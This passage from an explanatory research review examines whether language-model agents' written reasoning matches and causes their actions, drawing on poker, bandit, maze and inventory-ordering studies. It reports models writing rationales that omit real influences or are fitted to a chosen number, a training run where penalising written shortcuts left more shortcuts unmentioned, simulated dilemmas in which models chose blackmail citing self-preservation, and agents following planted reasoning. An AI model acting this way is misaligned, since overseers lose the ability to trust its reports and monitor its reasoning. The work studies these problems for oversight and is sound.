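The parser makes mistakes because it takes the last phrase that fits its patterns, while a player who reasons in prose mentions several actions before or after choosing one. The same error would occur with orders. An agent might write, "I will order 27. Ordering 93 would fill the shelf but leave me overstocked when the ships land." A parser that takes the last quantity would read 93 and record a mismatch of 66 units, although the agent ordered 27, as it said it would.

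The parser also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's. Haiku's 26.4% is therefore based on roughly 200 responses, of which the parser flagged about 52.

Wang is probably right to treat the higher rates as largely a measurement error, but checking the decision line could miss some real contradictions. For example, an agent could conclude in its prose that raising is best, then write "call" on the decision line and call. The response would pass because the line and the action agree, and only the parser could detect the contradiction. Someone would have to read the flagged responses to count such cases.

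The explicit-line test is also easy to pass, because the model does little more than copy its decision into a machine-readable format a line or two after writing it. An ordering agent that settles on a quantity, then checks two suppliers' scorecards and books a shipping route before submitting the order, has more opportunity to order a different quantity.

The automatic graders in Young's study of hints disagreed most when the hint was someone else's opinion. One classified 97% of the reasoning as faithful and another 54%. They disagreed on 885 cases, and the same grader gave the more favorable rating in 883 of them. These graders had to interpret prose, which two programs reading a line that contains only the number 27 would not have to do.

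### Conclusions that do not follow from the stated rule

Haiku was much less reliable at getting from its own numbers to a decision. In the games with four labelled lines, it missed the reference action 731 times, and Wang could sort 653 of these misses by cause. In 218 of the 653 (33.4%), Haiku stated reasonable inputs and the correct rule, then announced a decision that contradicted them. The rest divided roughly evenly between badly wrong equity estimates and borderline cases, where a small change in equity would have changed the reference action.

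In one hand, Haiku stated an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. Its stated rule was to raise if equity was more than 0.05 above the pot odds, a threshold of 0.217, but it did not raise. The first version of Wang's paper quotes a similar hand with pot odds of 0.25. Haiku correctly calculated a threshold of 0.30, wrote that 0.42 was "not significantly above" it, and called. The stated rule did not require equity to be significantly above the threshold. Haiku added that condition, much as GPT-4 cut 15 units from a correctly calculated order to reduce the risk of a surplus.

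However, the prompt dictated the text of the rule line, and Haiku copied it out. When Haiku departs from that rule, it is disobeying an instruction, but it may be consistently following some other rule. It may even be playing better poker, because raising with a 42% chance of winning is often unwise. The written steps and the decision still don't match, but the mismatch does not show that Haiku was unable to apply its own beliefs.

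DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, made this kind of error far less often:

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that a program could read | 95% | 62% |
| Misses that Wang could sort | 653 | 466 |
| Misapplied rule, as a share of those misses | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Misapplied rule, as a share of all readable decisions | 11.3% | 3.1% |
| Stated equity within 0.15 of the simulated value | 68.8% | 64.2% |

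The first row covers only 62% of DeepSeek's roughly 2,030 decisions, because DeepSeek sometimes ended its turn before writing the labelled lines. Its worst reasoning could be in the 770 or so missing responses, but they are unlikely to explain why its misapplication rate is lower than Haiku's. About a quarter of the missing decisions would have to be misapplications, eight times the rate in the readable ones, to bring DeepSeek's overall rate up to Haiku's 11.3%.

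DeepSeek's caution may have moved to an earlier step, the equity estimate. When that estimate was far off, it was too low about four times in five. An agent that underestimates its hand and then applies the rule perfectly will also play too timidly, but it will pass every check that its action follows from its estimate. Similarly, a purchasing agent could order too little because its demand forecast is biased downward, and a check on the calculation alone would find that it had subtracted stock and supply line correctly.

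The first version of the paper attributed 65% of Haiku's errors to misapplied rules, based on a 50-hand run with 791 decisions. The later version put the share at 33%, based on a run more than twice as large. Because the share roughly halved between versions, it is a poor basis for general claims about how often models break their stated rules. In both versions, execution was more reliable than derivation.

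Another poker study, *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the later stages of a hand are harder to explain. Agents wrote a short narrative and a machine-readable record of their reasoning before each action, and a rule-based program and a language model checked both against the cards and the odds. Explanations were mostly faithful before the first shared cards appeared, but "rationalized" ones became more common afterward. That category includes contradictions, implausible justifications and explanations that left out relevant beliefs, so the result does not separate faulty derivation from these other problems.

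### Is the caution real?

When Haiku broke the stated rule, it almost always erred toward caution. In 217 of the 218 misapplications (99.5%), it called, checked or folded when it should have been more aggressive. Wang takes this as evidence of hedging. A model that could not compare two decimals would make mistakes in both directions.

The 99.5% is hard to interpret because Wang does not report how often the rule called for a raise. When the rule calls for a raise, every error is cautious because no action is bolder, whereas every error is bold when it calls for a fold. A model that departed from the rule at random would therefore score 100% on caution if the rule always called for a raise.

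A rough calculation suggests that Haiku leaned toward caution. If it had no such preference and broke the rule equally often whatever the rule required, the rule would have had to require a raise in more than 95% of its decisions for Haiku to have even a 5% chance of making at most one bold error in 218. That share seems too high. In Wang's example prompt, the pot holds 15 chips and a call costs 10, so the pot odds are 0.40. An average hand against three opponents has an equity of 0.25, so the rule requires a fold. Such hands should be common in the first round of betting.

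It is less clear what the model was being cautious about. When nobody has bet, a call costs nothing and the pot odds are zero, so under the rule a player should raise with any equity above 0.05, which covers almost every hand. Checking with an equity of 0.25 is normal play, but it counts as a misapplication with a margin of 0.20. In the first version of the paper, the average margin was 0.22. Wang cites that large margin as a sign that the errors were not slips of arithmetic, but we would also expect it if many of them were ordinary checks.

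The breakdown also covers only decisions that missed the reference action. Suppose a hand has a true equity of 0.43 and pot odds of 0.40, so the reference action is to call. Haiku writes an equity of 0.35, which means it should fold by its own rule, but it calls anyway. This is a bold derivation error, but it isn't counted because the call matches the reference. Cautious errors can go uncounted in the same way when the model overestimates its hand. The 11.3% is therefore a minimum for how often Haiku's decisions contradicted its own lines, and the balance between cautious and bold errors among the missing cases is unknown. Checking every decision against the agent's own lines, whether or not it matched the reference, would provide both the full rate and the balance.

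### Telling the model to follow the rule

If Haiku was hedging by choice, a firm instruction should make it hedge less. Wang prompted the model to apply the rule mechanically, to add no caveats about its hand, and to raise whenever the rule required it, even with a weak-looking hand. With this prompt, the misapplication rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8%.

This supports the hedging explanation, since an instruction would not have taught Haiku to compare decimals. But the new prompt told Haiku to raise, and nearly all its mistakes had been failures to raise. A model that became more aggressive would show the same improvement without following the rule any more closely. In an ordering task, the equivalent would be telling an agent that trims its orders never to trim them. A fairer instruction would require only that the submitted quantity equal the calculated one, without mentioning a direction.

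Wang also reports that putting the rule in the prompt did not reliably improve play, and infers that Haiku knows the rule but has difficulty applying it. The experiment supports this only weakly. The prompt with the rule allowed no written reasoning, so the best comparison is the plain prompt that also allowed none. Haiku matched the reference action in 54.6% of decisions with the rule, against 53.1% with the plain prompt. Flash-Lite did worse with the rule, at 49.3% against 55.9%. The rule was also worded as "call or raise" when equity exceeded the pot odds, while the reference action in most of those cases was a raise, so a model could follow the rule by calling and still be marked wrong.

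A more drastic remedy is to take the calculation away from the model. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes ToolPoker, a system in which external software works out the move and the language model explains it. Similarly, a company could have ordinary inventory software compute the order and the model write the rationale. The quantity would then follow the rule every time, but the rationale would describe the software's decision and wouldn't show how the model itself would order.

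### Knowing which button to press

The most widely cited numbers on the knowing-doing gap come from a different kind of gap, the failure to explore. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems, in which the model faces a row of coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own hidden average, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can. Pressing the best button so far gives a reasonable reward, but an untried button might give more.

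A standard method called UCB, for upper confidence bound, gives each button a value:

value = average reward + √(2 ln t/n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number of times the player has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the player learns more about the button. For an untried button, n is zero and the bonus is infinite, so UCB picks every button once before repeating any.

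The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, the largest of the three models, to write out the UCB method, compute the value of each button and act on the result. They ran 64 bandits for 50 presses each, a total of 3,200 decisions. They recomputed the true values from the record of rewards, and counted a rationale as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button. 87% of the rationales were correct.

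An action counted as optimal if it had the highest value of all the buttons, and as greedy if it had the highest value only among the buttons already tried. Of all decisions, 58.1% combined a correct rationale with a greedy action, 21.6% a correct rationale with the optimal action, and 10.6% a correct rationale with some other action. These add up to 90.3%, slightly more than the 87% in the paper's text. Of the actions that followed a correct rationale, 64% were greedy (58.1 divided by 90.3), which is the figure others usually quote, and only 24% were optimal.

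These definitions make the result narrower than it sounds, because the gap consists largely of the model's failure to try new buttons. Once the model has tried every button, the best tried button is also the best overall, so choosing it counts as optimal. Every greedy action in the table must therefore have occurred while at least one button was still untried.

The same definitions inflate the 87%. While any button is untried, the highest value is infinite, so a model can identify it without calculating anything else correctly. In the example Schmied and colleagues print, Gemma had pressed blue four times and green seven times. It gave their values as 1.17 and 1.47, but the formula gives about 1.58 and 1.62. It correctly listed the other buttons' values as infinite, but then said green had the highest value and pressed it, explaining that green's value was "high enough to warrant another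 try".

This is a clear failure of derivation, because infinity is more than 1.47. Like Haiku when it hedged, the model acknowledged the rule and then added a reason to depart from it. The researchers tried stronger wording, telling Gemma to prioritize untried buttons and explaining that an infinite value is always higher than a finite one, but here the results stayed about the same. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and, at 27 billion parameters, is small by current standards, so these results are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do.

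Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning. In this method, the model generates reasoning and an action, and training makes the reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. With ten buttons, the share of buttons the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points after training. The model also became less likely to repeat the button that appeared most often in its recent history. When that button had appeared only a few times, the share of repeats fell from 70% to 35%. Adding a reward for each new button during training raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70%.

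They conclude that the training narrows the knowing-doing gap. Better exploration makes this plausible, but they measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter model, because the smaller ones had trouble computing the UCB values. They did not compare how well rationales matched actions before and after training. A model that explores more may have learned to act on its calculations, or to press new buttons regardless of what it writes.

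The closest equivalent in ordering is an agent that keeps selling out. Because lost sales aren't recorded, it sees only what it sold, not what customers wanted, and can learn the true demand only by ordering more than usual. An agent that writes "I should test a larger order" and then repeats last week's quantity has the same problem as Gemma with its buttons.

### Labelled lines for an order

A purchasing agent could fill in similar lines before each order: forecast, stock, supply line, rule, calculated quantity and submitted quantity. Software can check most of them if the rule is specific enough to compute.

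Suppose a shop's weekly report lists 23 kettles in stock, 48 on order and no backlog, with average sales of 21.6 a week. The shop's policy is to hold four weeks of expected sales plus 18 spare, counting both kettles in stock and those on order. The supplier ships kettles in cases of 6, and the ordering software accepts no more than 36 at a time. The agent fills in its lines as follows.

| Line | Agent's entry | What the program compares it with | Result |
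|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 22 a week | Recent average of 21.6, with a tolerance of 10% | Pass |
| Stock | 23 | 23 in the report | Pass |
| Supply line | 38 | 48 in the report | Fail: wrong input |
| Rule | 4 × forecast + 18 − stock − supply line | The shop's policy | Pass |
| Calculated quantity | 40 | 88 + 18 − 23 − 38 = 45, from the agent's own entries | Fail: 5 too low |
| Submitted quantity | 36 | 40, rounded to 42 for full cases, then capped at 36 | Pass |

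The calculated quantity needs some tolerance, because the agent may have shown a rounded forecast but calculated with the exact one. A forecast written as 22 could be anything from 21.5 to 22.5. Over four weeks that changes the result by up to 2 kettles in either direction, so the program should accept anything from 43 to 47. The agent's 40 is outside that range.

The program should use the agent's own supply-line figure of 38 for this step, even though that figure is wrong. With the correct figure, the calculation would have given 35, and one misread number would count as two failures.

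The final order happens to be right. An agent with no errors would have calculated 35 and rounded up to 36 to order full cases. This agent reached 36 by misreading the supply line, trimming the result without explanation and hitting the cap. A manager who looked only at the order would miss both errors, as would an analyst who, like Wang, sorted only the decisions that missed the reference. The same errors would affect the order in a week when the cap did not hide them.

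Caps can also create mismatches that the agent didn't cause. If the agent submits 42 and the software reduces it to 36, an analyst who has only the purchase records will think the agent changed the quantity. The log should therefore record both the quantity the agent submitted and the quantity the software accepted.

The agent sometimes has good reason to depart from the rule, such as an upcoming holiday or recent short deliveries from the supplier. An extra line for adjustments would let it write "−5, because sales have been uneven", and the 40 would then follow from its entries. The analyst could collect these adjustments over many weeks and check whether they tend to go in one direction. Orders suit this check better than poker actions because an order can usually be above or below the rule's quantity. The exceptions are weeks when the rule gives zero or the maximum, which the analyst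 should count separately.

The results should also include every order, the failure rate for each line, and the share of responses the program could not read. Otherwise, an agent that leaves out the lines in its most difficult weeks would look better than it is.

Passing every check would still not prove that the written steps caused the order. Requiring the labeled lines may also change what the agent orders, as Wang acknowledges may happen with the poker lines. An agent that has to write down its supply line may start to subtract it, and the test would then find good reasoning that the agent doesn't use without the labels. Such effects can be large. In the bandit experiments with ten buttons, Gemma 2 27B tried about 65% of the buttons when prompted to reason before each choice, and 25% when prompted to give only the choice.

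A researcher can measure this by giving the agent the same weekly reports with and without the labels, several times each, and comparing the orders. If the orders differ, the results apply only to the labelled version. A company could then keep the labels in daily use, so that the version it tests is the one that places its orders.

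## Tests of whether the stated reasoning causes the action

An agent can fill in every labelled line correctly, submit the quantity it calculated, and still have chosen that quantity for some other reason. The stated reasoning and the order come from the same model reading the same report, so they will often match even if neither influenced the other.

To find out whether the reasoning produced the order, a researcher must change one thing, keep everything else the same and run the agent again. Most published experiments of this kind use exam questions, mathematics, games or computer tasks instead of ordering.

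### Changing an input

The simplest experiment is to change a fact that the rationale names, such as the unit cost, and compare the orders and the reasons over many runs. Liu and colleagues did nearly this in the newsvendor task, where GPT-4o, once given the formula, adjusted its orders to a new cost as its stated rule required.

If changing a factor in the prompt, such as a cost, changes both the order and the stated reason, that factor probably affects the order. The sentence that names the factor may still have no effect, because the new value in the prompt can affect the order directly rather than through the stated reason. This kind of test also covers only the factors that researchers choose to change.

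### Cues that the reasons leave out

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, looked for influences that a model's explanation omits. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning before each answer. They then added a cue unrelated to which answer was right, either by making (A) the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt or by having the user mention a hunch about the answer. Across 13 kinds of task, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points as the models moved toward the cued answer, and their explanations almost never mentioned the cue.

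If adding the cue to the same question changes the model's answer, the cue caused the change, and an explanation that doesn't mention it omits a cause. But the written steps may still have led to the answer. The cue could have biased how the model read the evidence in those steps, which then produced the wrong choice.

*Thought Branches* (2025) supports this view. When a hint affected the output without appearing in the reasoning, its influence on the text was subtle, built up gradually, and persisted after the researchers removed the hint. Someone who checked the reasoning one sentence at a time might therefore find nothing wrong.

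Newer models seem to admit to using at least some kinds of hint far more often, according to the automatic graders in Young's study.

Liu and colleagues unintentionally ran something like a hidden-cue test on ordering. GPT-4o's orders depended partly on which product came first, and this did not appear in its quoted reasons. In a deliberate test, an invoice reference that happens to contain the number 60 would be a cleaner cue than a line such as "the previous manager usually ordered 60". The manager's usual order is reasonable evidence about demand, so an agent that moves toward 60 may be behaving sensibly.

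### Cutting the reasoning short

To find out whether a model's stated reasoning affects its answer, a researcher has to change the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the reasoning off partway and made the model answer at once, inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the reasoning, and replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is cut off, the model did not need the missing part. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely from task to task, and on most tasks the larger models depended on it less.

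Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made the cut after every sentence. They tested three open-weight reasoning models on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. After sentence i, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it, p(i). The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest jump:

Δ(i) = p(i) − p(i − 1)

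For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer tended to appear suddenly. The models also tended to settle on an answer early, Gemma 4 often after only 13% to 23% of its reasoning and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. They kept writing after that, often with wording that suggested doubt and double-checking, but the answer rarely changed.

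As a further check, the researchers altered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on a hard mathematics test. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary, and in 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. Altering half the numbers instead lowered these rates to 27% and 72%.

The comparison slightly favors finding a larger effect for the earlier text. In the runs with early damage, the researchers also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later steps in which to catch the error. In the runs with late damage, the model could still read the original calculation. Corrupting the later text changed the answer in 28% of runs, so the answer is not completely independent of that text, although corrupted numbers may have an influence that correct ones would not.

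The experiment also excluded problems that the model could answer correctly without any reasoning, and routine orders may resemble those problems. If an agent would order 24 units without writing any reasoning, it has already chosen that quantity before it starts its rationale, so the rationale can't change the order.

Okcu and colleagues found the same early settling in an agent that chooses actions. In their text maze, gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key and get through a door. They forced it to choose one of four moves at many points in its reasoning. In the median case, its preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the model also explicitly announced its choice in the text. Its preference had settled before the announcement in all but one of these, typically 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) earlier.

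The preferred move changed about six times per decision before settling, so the early reasoning probably influenced the final choice. But a sentence such as "so I will order 30" may report a choice the agent made several paragraphs earlier. If so, checking that the agent submits the quantity it announces is an easy test to pass and reveals little about how it chose the number.

### Swapping and editing the reasoning

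A more direct test gives the agent reasoning it produced for a different situation. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) did this with agents that move files. The researchers wrote pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked and let the agent reason about each. They then attached the reasoning for the unlocked file to the history in which the file was locked.

Qwen3-8B never moved a locked file with its own reasoning, but did so in 43 of 114 pairs with the swapped reasoning. It moved the unlocked file in only 45 pairs, so nearly every move that could carry over did. With the swapped reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs, the same number as for the unlocked file. Changing only the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the action in at most two pairs. These agents acted on their reasoning even when the history contradicted it.

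Editing only the explicit statements about the lock had much less effect, changing the move in just one pair. Perhaps the rest of the reasoning still contained a plan to move the file or leave it alone, and the agent followed that plan. If so, deleting a sentence about port congestion from an ordering agent's reasoning might change nothing, because the reasoning would still contain the larger order that the congestion led to. Swapping the reasoning did not always change the action either. In one set where the lock changed partway through, reasoning cut moves of the locked file from 98 to 7, but swapping it made little difference.

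Okcu and colleagues made 396 mismatched pairs, each combining the maze from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model gave an average probability of 60% to 67% to the move that belonged to the transplanted reasoning and 13% to 17% to the move it had made in the actual maze. In 201 cases, they added a single sentence asserting that the second-choice move was correct. The model switched every time its confidence in its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that confidence was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed its choice in under 10% of cases.

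Planted text can thus steer an agent, but that does not prove that the agent's own sentences normally do. *Thought Branches* uses resampling to test whether they do. It removes a sentence, lets the model continue from that point many times, and compares what the model does. The model may restate the removed idea in different words, so the study also counts how many attempts it takes to get rid of the idea, and measures the idea's effect from runs in which it never returns.

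They applied this to simulated dilemmas in which a model can blackmail someone. The models sometimes wrote about preserving themselves, which sounds like a motive, but removing those sentences had only a small effect on whether the models chose blackmail. A reason can be prominent, plausible and specific, and still contribute little to the action. The same might be true of an ordering agent that mentions a risk of shortage every week.

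Training can change how often an agent follows a written rationale. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) inserted a plausible but wrong rationale before each of 400 choices between two actions in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The original model followed the rationale 81.75% of the time and chose the right action 2.25% of the time. After training to judge which of two actions is better, it followed the rationale 28.25% of the time and chose the right action 50.75% of the time.

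This is an improvement for anyone who wants a reliable agent, but it leaves unclear whether the agent's stated reasons guide its choices. The trained model may have learned to spot bad arguments, in which case its own good arguments could still guide it. Or it may have learned to choose without relying much on any rationale. Inserting correct rationales for difficult choices would help separate these explanations, since they would not improve the choices of a model that ignores rationales.

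### Beliefs decoded from inside the model

Other researchers study the model's activations instead of its written reasons. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A probe is a small statistical model that predicts some fact from these numbers.

To build one for an ordering agent, a researcher could record its activations on 1,000 weekly reports and label each report by whether the port was congested. If h is the list of activations, a linear probe finds weights w and a constant b so that

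probability of congestion = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

fits the labels as closely as possible. The researcher then tests it on new reports. If it predicts well, information about congestion is present in the activations in a form that a simple formula can extract.

The agent may not use the information that a probe decodes. Activations contain a great deal about whatever the model has just read. A probe could probably decode the day of the week from the date on the report, for example, but few people would conclude that the day affected the order. A probe can also do some of the inference itself. To show that a decoded belief affects the action, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the action changes too.

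A model's need for a tool can be easy to decode. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) used probes to predict whether six models needed an outside tool for a question before the models had written anything. Given one question that needed a tool and one that did not, the probes ranked the pair correctly 89% to 96% of the time. They detected the need even when the model failed to act on it.

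Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, tried to locate where that failure happens. They asked four small models each question ten times without tools. If a model got a question wrong even once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. Then they offered a calculator or a search engine and recorded whether the model used it. Tool use did not match need in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. When the two models they traced in detail made this mistake, a probe had usually identified correctly whether the tool was needed, but the model did the opposite.

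Many of these mismatches would not worry a manager. In 1,526 of Qwen3-8B's 1,666 arithmetic mismatches, the model used a calculator for a sum it could do alone, which is often a sensible precaution. The probe may also be detecting the length of a sum rather than a belief about needing help. Cheng and colleagues note that difficulty is easier to see on the surface of an arithmetic problem than in a factual question. When they used the probe to force or block tool calls, Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatch rate fell from 41.6% to 9.4%, so the information was useful to an outside program, whether or not the model had been using it.

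In strategic games studied by Sobotka and colleagues, probes identified information such as an opponent's strategy or hidden card more accurately than the models' own verbal answers in four of five comparisons. An agent's written forecast might therefore be a poor guide to the information it has. In simple repeated games, Llama 3.1 70B would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over its actual play by playing the best response to its decoded belief.

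That figure is less striking because the belief was how often the opponent chose each action, and a simple predictor trained on the visible history did nearly as well as the probe. The result may show little more than that the prompt contained useful information and the model played badly. The prompt also warned that players might adapt, although this opponent never did, so the model had some reason not to rely entirely on past frequencies. The model also had to answer with a single letter, without any written reasoning.

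Sobotka and colleagues also pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices toward the expected ones in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss-20b at poker, it did no better than chance. Stating the decoded belief in the prompt affected the choices much more strongly but did not reliably improve the payoffs.

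The contrast between prediction and control was even sharper in the maze. Okcu and colleagues could predict from the activations how decided the model was, but pushing the activations toward a particular move produced that move in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Replacing the activations for 12 tokens worked in 20.8% of cases. Different edits might work better, so these results do not prove that the model did not use the information.

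Their estimate that reasoning narrows the belief-action gap also depends on the preferences they inferred from the model's moves, separately before and after reasoning. These preferences predicted 29.2% of moves in new states before reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing among four moves, and 45.2% after. Some of the narrowing could come from this better fit rather than from the model acting more consistently on its beliefs.

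### When and how the agent writes its reasons

A language model writes from left to right, so a reason that comes after the quantity cannot have caused it. This also applies when an agent submits both in a single software call with the quantity field first. If the rationale comes first, it can influence the quantity but does not necessarily do so, since the quantity may already be fixed before the model writes the rationale.

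Hidden reasoning also complicates these tests. A reasoning model may compare several quantities over a few thousand words, choose 30, and then write a two-sentence rationale followed by the number 30. The rationale appears before the quantity, but the model wrote it after deciding. It may still be an accurate summary, but it leaves things out, and the model may include the considerations that sound best to a manager rather than those that determined the quantity. Deleting a sentence from the rationale would then tell a researcher very little, because the model could still read its full reasoning.

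Researchers can test the hidden reasoning itself only if they can see it and make the model continue from an edited version. The maze, file and truncation experiments used open-weight models, which allow both. Companies that buy access to a closed model often get only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

Training also shapes the written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

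If those percentages are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, then for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty took effect, the model discussed about 89 and didn't mention about 11. Afterward, it discussed about 35 and didn't mention about 20. The total would have fallen by about 45%, but the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have nearly doubled, so a monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

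A company could make the same mistake with ordering agents. Suppose its managers reject any order for which the agent writes that it copied last week's quantity, and the company later trains the agent on those decisions. The agent might stop copying, or it might keep copying and write about safety stock instead. The company couldn't tell which had happened from the rationales alone.

### Does a theorem rule out checking reasons by reading them?

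The proof in *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) does not support the paper's much stronger claim that nobody can reliably tell from text alone how far an agent's actions differ from its promises. If the claim were true, reading rationales without an order log would be pointless.

Write B for the agent's behavior and Y for its text. Shin defines the gap through the part of the behavior that the text does not predict:

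D = B − E[B | Y]

Here E[B | Y] is the best prediction of the behavior from the text. The proof then assumes that D is statistically independent of Y, so the text contains no information about D by construction. This does not establish how good the prediction is. For example, if an agent writes "ordering 60" and then orders 60, give or take 2 units at random, the text predicts the order very well even though it contains no information about the random deviation.

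The assumption that D is independent of Y is less plausible for behavior that either happens or doesn't. Suppose agents that write detailed notes follow an instruction 90% of the time, and agents that write brief notes follow it 20% of the time. D is then 0.1 or −0.9 for the first group and 0.8 or −0.2 for the second, so its distribution depends on the text. D can be independent of Y only if every kind of text goes with the same rate of compliance, in which case the theorem assumes its conclusion, or if the text fully determines whether the agent complies, in which case there is no gap to hide.

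Shin's other theorem is that training that rewards only text makes the gap inevitable. Shin proves that two models can earn the same reward and behave differently, but then asserts without further argument that promises will exceed compliance on average. The same reasoning is also consistent with a model that does as instructed.

The experiments do not depend on either proof, because Shin compared what the agents promised with logs of what they did. Shin told six models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, to go through 50 files one at a time. When the instructions did not emphasize this method, no model followed it in any of the 60 sessions, although Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to in all ten of its sessions. Explicitly banning batch reading raised compliance to 90% or more for four of the six models. On a different task, where agents were told to record a rationale for each decision, compliance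 averaged 97%. An agent that gives a reason with every order may still have skipped the checks it was supposed to make first.

### Three changes to one order

A hypothetical agent orders garden hoses for a shop. Its weekly report lists average sales of 20 a week, 18 hoses in stock, 30 on order and a delivery delay of two weeks. The agent writes: "Deliveries take two weeks, so I need to cover three weeks of sales, or 60, plus a reserve of 12. I have 48 in stock and on order, so I will order 24."

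A researcher first doubles the delay stated in the report to four weeks. Under the agent's stated rule, the order must now cover five weeks of sales, so it should rise to 100 + 12 − 48 = 64, or slightly more if the reserve also grows. The researcher runs the original, this version, and a third version that changes only the supplier's address 50 times each. If orders vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.6, so a rise of 40 would be easy to detect.

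| | Rationale cites the four-week delay | Rationale does not reflect the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Order rises to about 64** | The delay affects the order, as the agent states | The delay affects the order, but the reason omits it |
| **Order stays near 24** | The agent cites the delay, but it has no visible effect | The agent may have missed the new figure |

An order that stays near 24 could also have a simpler cause, such as a limit on order size, and the researcher should rule that out first.

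Next, the researcher restores the two-week delay and deletes the sentence about it from the reasoning. The researcher also deletes everything after that sentence, because otherwise the agent would read "I will order 24" and order 24. The agent then continues the reasoning from where the text was cut, and the researcher discards any continuation that mentions the delay again. If the orders change, writing the sentence helped produce the original quantity, but if they stay at 24, the agent didn't need to write the sentence to arrive at that quantity.

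A stated reason can be true even if deleting it leaves the order unchanged. If doubling the delay raises the order but deleting the sentence about the delay has no effect, the agent is probably taking the delay straight from the report. The delay is then a real cause of the order, although the text of the rationale is not. A manager can rely on such a reason to predict what will happen when deliveries slow down, but not to control the agent by correcting its reasoning.

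For a sharper result, the researcher can change "two weeks" to "four weeks" in the reasoning while the report still lists two, then again remove the rest and let the agent continue. Orders near 64 would mean the agent follows its own text over the report, like the agents that moved locked files. Orders near 24 would mean it went back to the report, perhaps because it noticed the error.

Finally, the researcher asks for the quantity first and then the reason, with hidden reasoning switched off if the model allows it. If the orders look the same as before, writing the reason first makes no visible difference here. Suppose instead that the orders now average 35. The agent has to explain a number its usual calculation does not produce, and it could do so by raising the reserve from 12 to 23, since 60 + 23 − 48 = 35. If the stated reserve rises and falls with the order across runs while the report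 stays the same, the agent is probably fitting the reason to the number.

Liu and colleagues ran part of the first test on real ordering agents, but they did not count how often the reasons changed with the orders. The experiments that deleted or swapped reasoning used tasks involving files, mazes, household chores and mathematics. Testing all six versions of the hose example would take about 300 runs, not counting discarded ones, on a model whose reasoning the researcher can edit.

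## How well stated reasons predict an agent's next orders

A manager may care more about what the agent will order next week than about what caused last week's order. A rationale that helps predict the next order is useful even if nobody knows how the agent arrived at its quantity. Testing whether rationales help requires only the weekly reports, the rationales and the orders, so a company can run the test on a closed model whose hidden reasoning it never sees. Nobody seems to have published such a test on an ordering agent, and the existing tests mostly use yes-or-no questions.

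### Guessing the answer to a changed question

Counterfactual simulatability is how well a reader who has seen a model's answer and explanation can predict the same model's answer to a changed question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this to explanations in ordinary prose. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would then expect it to answer "yes" when asked whether penguins can fly. If it answers "no", the answer is correct, but the explanation misled the reader about how the model answers.

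Similarly, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but it answered "no" when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there.

Chen and colleagues score explanations on precision and generality. Precision is the share of predictions that match the model's actual answers, excluding questions where the explanation is not enough to predict an answer. Generality measures how varied the remaining questions are. For an ordering agent, "I top up to 90 units, counting units on order" is enough to predict the order in almost any week, while "a school placed a bulk order" is enough in very few.

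Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, where random guessing would give 50%. Precision did not correlate with how factually correct and coherent people found the explanations, so a rationale that a manager finds convincing may be no better for forecasting than an unconvincing one. The 80% is also hard to interpret because readers might have predicted many of the answers without any explanation.

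### Comparing predictions with and without the explanation

Later studies therefore collect two predictions of the model's answer to a changed question. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor, which can be a person or another model, first predicts from the original question, the model's answer to it and the changed question, and then predicts again with the model's explanation added. Any improvement comes from adding the explanation.

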